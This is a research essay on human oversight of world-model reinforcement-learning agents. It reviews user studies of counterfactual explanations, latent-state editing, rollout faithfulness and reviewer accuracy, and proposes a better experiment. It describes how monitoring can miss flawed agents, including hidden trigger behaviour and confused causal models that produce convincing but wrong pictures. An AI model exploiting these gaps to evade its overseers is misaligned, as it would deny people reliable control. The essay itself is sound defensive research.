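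Buçinca and colleagues also tested a popular performance measure, which asks people to predict the AI's decision from its explanation. Results on that task didn't predict how well people made actual decisions with the system either. A score for predicting a game agent's next move is better evidence of understanding than a rating, but it is still a proxy for other abilities, such as knowing when to overrule the agent. Similarly, in the Pacman and dragon-game studies, people who did better on one task did no better at choosing between agents.

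Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it works. They want studies to measure what people do, for example when they debug an agent or work alongside one, and they regard ratings as a useful addition. The evidence here is consistent with their view. A developer might well want to know that users dislike an effective explanation, since those users may switch it off.

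Confidence ratings could be more informative if researchers compared them for right and wrong answers. If people averaged 4.5 out of 5 when right and 2.5 when wrong, their confidence would be a useful signal of when to seek help, even if they made many mistakes. If they averaged 4 in both cases, a supervisor could not use their confidence to judge which answers were likely to be right. Amitai and colleagues asked for a rating with every answer, so their data would allow this comparison.

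## What the experiments imply for overseeing world-model agents

Suppose the warehouse robot has a world model, and its manager wants to know whether it turned because of the worker. An engineer could look for the answer by changing the robot's latent state, in five steps:

1. **Edit** the numbers in the latent state that represent the worker.
2. **Rerun** the policy on the edited state to see which action it picks, or let the world model continue from there to produce an imagined rollout.
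3. **Decode** the result into pictures.
4. **Select** a few cases to show from the many that the software could generate.
5. **Judge** from the pictures whether the robot is fit for use, which is the manager's part.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people the effects of editing a world-model agent's latent state, let alone taken them through all five steps. The Space Invaders pictures came from altering the latent state of an agent with no world model, whereas the coffee-making agent had a world model but its pictures were generated by a reverse world model, without editing the latent state. The evidence from user studies is better for selecting and judging than for editing and rerunning.

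### Editing the right numbers

The closest human test of internal edits used a language model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for activation patching, which copies a piece of a network's internal state from one run into another. A user can run one prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower and another about the city of the Colosseum, then drag a state from the first run onto the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that state carried the information that changed the answer.

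The researchers compared 32 people who used this tool with 29 who used Transformer Explainer, an interactive lesson on how language models are built. None had a formal background in AI. The patching group answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions correctly, and the other group 8.66. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for the patching group to 0.34 more, so the result is inconclusive. The questions also covered how language models produce text in general, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether people draw the right conclusion from an edit. More encouragingly, 21 of the 32 people in the patching group tried prompts of their own, compared with one of the 29 in the other group.

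The tool displays each internal state as the words closest to it, so users can read what they are moving. A robot's latent state has no such labels. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out that the states learned by models like Dreamer need not have a causal or semantic interpretation. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3. The part that compresses its video frames learns only to reconstruct them, so nothing in its training distinguishes what the agent controls, or what affects the reward, from everything else. An engineer who tries to delete the worker from the latent state might also alter the shelf behind them.

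Some edits do work in very small models. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies a model with 192 internal numbers that predicts the collisions of two objects. Edits along four directions could make its prediction follow a chosen counterfactual path. However, the training data included examples of such edits, and the directions are specific to one trained copy of the model.

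### Rerunning the model and drawing the result

The effect of an edit can also fade as the model continues predicting on its own. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a single edit to the internal state of three world models and followed the predictions for eight more steps. As an ideal case, they copied in the state the model would have computed from the real observation. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit.

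The manager's engineer can't use the ideal edit, because there is no real observation of that moment without the worker. The engineer would have to use a learned editing rule instead, and those performed much worse. For DreamerV3 in Crafter, the combination used in the coffee study, the ideal edit improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points immediately and by 1.2 points on average over the next eight steps. The best of ten learned rules improved accuracy by about 0.3 points on either measure. Software did all the scoring, so the study doesn't show whether a person would notice the difference.

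DreamerV3's summary of the past may add to the problem. Yao and colleagues edited the predicted picture code but not the summary. An engineer who did the same could end up with a picture code that shows an empty aisle and a summary that still includes a worker.

Imagined rollouts can be wrong even when nobody has edited anything. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested three copies of a model of a simulated running robot. The robot's current speed could be read from the latent state, but the model's predictions of how different motor commands would change that speed were worse than predicting no effect. The internal features as a whole still moved in roughly the right direction, so a general measure of prediction error would have looked reassuring. Five copies of another model did not fail this badly, though they were still less accurate than the real outcomes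 would allow.

Chance can create further differences between two rollouts. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that many world models sample their next state at random to represent several possible futures. If the worker stands still in one rollout and walks away in the other, the manager can't attribute the different endings to the robot's action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore requires both rollouts in a counterfactual comparison to share the same hidden circumstances. Yao and colleagues used the same random numbers for the edited and unedited versions, and an oversight tool could do the same.

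People have successfully used generated pictures of Space Invaders, Pacman and the coffee kitchen, which is evidence that decoding latent states into pictures can help people understand an agent. But a DreamerV3 policy acts on the latent state, not on the decoded picture. The picture could show an empty aisle while the latent state still contains enough information about the worker to make the robot turn. An engineer can partly check for this by re-encoding the picture and testing whether the policy picks the same action. No user study has tested whether people are misled when the picture and the latent state disagree.

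### Choosing what the manager sees

The choice of moments affected people's scores in several experiments, but the researchers never had to choose among latent edits, which can differ in the moment, the object and the size of the change.

One rule is to show the manager the moments where the world model is least certain, but this would be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the manager most needs it. Engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several copies of a model and measuring how much their predictions differ. In a DreamerV3 study, Vakalis found that these differences identified the worst predictions only near situations covered in training.

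Ranking moments by the agent's own value estimates, as in the highway study, has a similar weakness. If a robot wrongly gives the same value to brushing past a worker and to keeping clear, the moment gets a score of zero and the manager never sees it.

### Why the manager's task is harder than the participants'

In the Space Invaders experiment, the researchers told participants that one of the two agents was flawed. In the coffee study, Singh and colleagues asked people to imagine finding out why a robot had failed, and every video contained a change to the kitchen. Participants in both studies could therefore keep looking until something seemed wrong. The manager doesn't know whether there is a problem to find, and has to decide when to stop looking.

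The flaws were also few and visible: an ignored ship in one study and one altered object per kitchen in the other. A flaw in a world model can be much harder to see. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes how, when a hidden cause affects both the actions and the outcome, a model can fit its training data by attributing the outcome to the wrong variable.

Suppose the robot's world model learned from recordings of human drivers who braked whenever a radio warned them that a worker was around the corner. The recordings don't include the radio warnings. The model might learn that braking makes workers appear, and its predictions for the recorded drives would still be accurate. When asked what would happen if the robot didn't brake, the model would show an empty aisle. Nothing in the picture would look odd, so the manager could conclude that braking was unnecessary.

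Finally, the agents were small. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) observes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. By comparison, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from recorded video.

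| | Coffee-making agent | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 25 million parameters | 2 billion parameters |
| Input | Picture of a 7-by-7 grid | 640-by-360-pixel video |
| Setting | One fixed kitchen per agent | Randomly generated worlds |
| Task | One coffee recipe | Finding a diamond, which takes a person about 24,000 actions |

Four snapshots covered a fair part of a coffee run, but in a diamond hunt they would cover only one action in 6,000 (author's arithmetic). The model's context also covers only the last 9.6 seconds, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. A single imagined rollout is therefore unlikely to show the manager how an early mistake ruins the attempt.

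The distinction between a flawed agent and a sound one also no longer holds at this scale. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its hour-long games but found a diamond in only 0.7%. When an agent fails this often at the full task, another failed game is weak evidence that it has a hidden defect.

Robot models are larger still. NVIDIA offers Cosmos 3, a model for robots and vehicles, with 16 billion or 64 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, robot policies built on smaller members of this family, with 4 billion and 16 billion parameters, predict their actions and future camera views together. A manager could watch these predictions without editing them. But if a robot predicts a clear aisle and then drives straight, the prediction may not be why it drives straight. Changing the prediction and rerunning the policy would test whether it is.

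### What 90% correct would mean for single agents

In the Space Invaders experiment, 90% of the people who saw generated pictures picked the flawed agent from the pair. A manager usually has one agent and must decide whether to flag it. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can translate results between the two tasks. The calculations in this example are the author's own.

Assume that an agent's pictures leave a reviewer with some degree of suspicion, which varies from agent to agent along a bell curve. The curve for flawed agents is higher on the scale than the curve for sound agents by a distance d′, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who sees a pair picks the more suspicious agent and is right with probability

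Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For this to equal 90%, d′ has to be about 1.8. If the reviewer instead judges agents singly and flags every agent above the midpoint between the two curves, the chance of catching a flawed agent is Φ(d′ / 2), or about 82%. The chance of wrongly flagging a sound one is about 18%.

Now suppose that one agent in 100 is flawed and the reviewer sees 10,000 agents. The reviewer flags 82 of the 100 flawed agents and about 1,806 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about 4% of the flagged agents are flawed. Among the agents that pass, roughly one in 450 is flawed instead of one in 100, but that still leaves 18 flawed agents.

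A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more flawed agents. If the reviewer wrongly flags only 1% of sound agents, about 23% of the flags are right, but the reviewer catches only about 30% of the flawed agents. A second reviewer could recheck every flagged agent. If the two made independent mistakes, about 17% of the agents flagged by both would be flawed. Reviewers who see the same misleading picture will probably make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

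The biggest assumption is that each reviewer is as accurate as the group. Thirty people each made one final choice, and 27 were right. Perhaps each would be right nine times out of ten. But the result would be the same if 24 people could always find the flaw and the other six guessed, with three guessing correctly. An accuracy of 90% would then be too low for most reviewers and much too high for the rest.

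The estimate also assumes that a reviewer can judge an agent just as well without a second one to compare it with, that other flaws are as visible as the ignored ship, and that reviewers' suspicion of flawed and sound agents follows two bell curves of equal width. Participants could also answer "can't tell", so the task wasn't a strict choice between two agents. Even if all these assumptions held, a sample of 30 is compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 97%, so between about 2% and 8% of flags would be correct.

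### A better test

A more realistic experiment would give trained reviewers one agent at a time and tell them only that it may have a flaw. The experiment should include several kinds of flaws, such as ignoring an object, showing a behavior only when something triggers it, giving too little weight to distant rewards, and relying on a world model that confuses cause and effect. Some agents should have no flaw, so that the experiment can measure false alarms.

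Everyone would watch the same videos of the agent. One group would also see pictures decoded from meaningful edits to the latent state. A second would see placebo pictures, decoded the same way from random edits of the same size. A third would see only the videos. Lincroft and colleagues cite evidence that saliency maps often look similar whether or not a network has learned anything. Comparing the first two groups would show whether reviewers learn from the content of the pictures or just look more carefully because they have pictures. Comparing each with the third would show whether either set of pictures helps.

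Reviewers would need thorough training. In a pilot of the patching tool, several of the ten philosophy graduate students still had trouble distinguishing its two techniques after an instructor's introduction and two hours of practice. Reviewers could practice on agents with known flaws until they reach a set score.

They should also record their confidence in each verdict as a percentage. In the patching study, participants were asked for a separate rating on each of nine topics, but 15 of the 61 gave all nine the same rating. Asking for confidence right after each verdict might produce more variation.

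The number of people needed depends on the improvement the experiment should be able to detect. For a rise in correct verdicts from p₁ to p₂, with 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 75% takes about 150 participants per group. Groups of 30, a typical size in experiments so far, are large enough to reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 90% (author's arithmetic).

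Finding 300 trained reviewers for two groups would be difficult, but each reviewer could judge several agents. If each judged ten, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, about 42 reviewers per group would be enough (author's arithmetic). The analysis would also have to account for differences between flaws, or one easy flaw could produce most of the effect. Lincroft and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences between their 13 questions.

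The experiment could begin with DreamerV3 rather than the largest models. Varying the kitchen layouts would remove the single "before" picture that may have made the coffee task easy. Dreamer 4 could come next, since its world model runs in real time on a single graphics processor.

### Relying on such explanations in the meantime

There is a reasonable case for using these explanations now, because the usual alternative is to look at scores, which can miss serious problems such as the ignored ship. Vakalis compared five sizes of a published world model and found that its reward predictions stayed accurate while its predictions of how actions affect the robot's movement got worse. The agent's performance fell along with the accuracy of the movement predictions, so an overseer who checked only the reward predictions would have had no warning.

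False alarms may also be acceptable. At the rates in the example, a reviewer flags about 22 sound agents for every flawed one. If a follow-up test takes an hour, finding a flawed agent takes about 23 hours of testing, which is worthwhile if the flaw could injure someone. Specialists with readable predictions have also found real, unplanted errors in an agent.

The case against relying on counterfactual explanations is strongest when a manager is deciding whether to approve an agent. In the example, nearly a fifth of flawed agents would pass, even though their flaw suited the explanation unusually well. A world model that confuses cause and effect would produce clear, convincing pictures of the wrong future. People's confidence may also be a poor guide, since in the study of highway agents' preferences they were about as confident when an explanation worked badly as when it worked well.

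For now, the pictures are better suited to investigating a known failure or deciding what to test next than to approving an agent. Each conclusion drawn from them also needs to be checked outside the model. If the pictures suggest that the robot turned because of the worker, the manager can send the robot down the same aisle with no one there to see whether it still turns.
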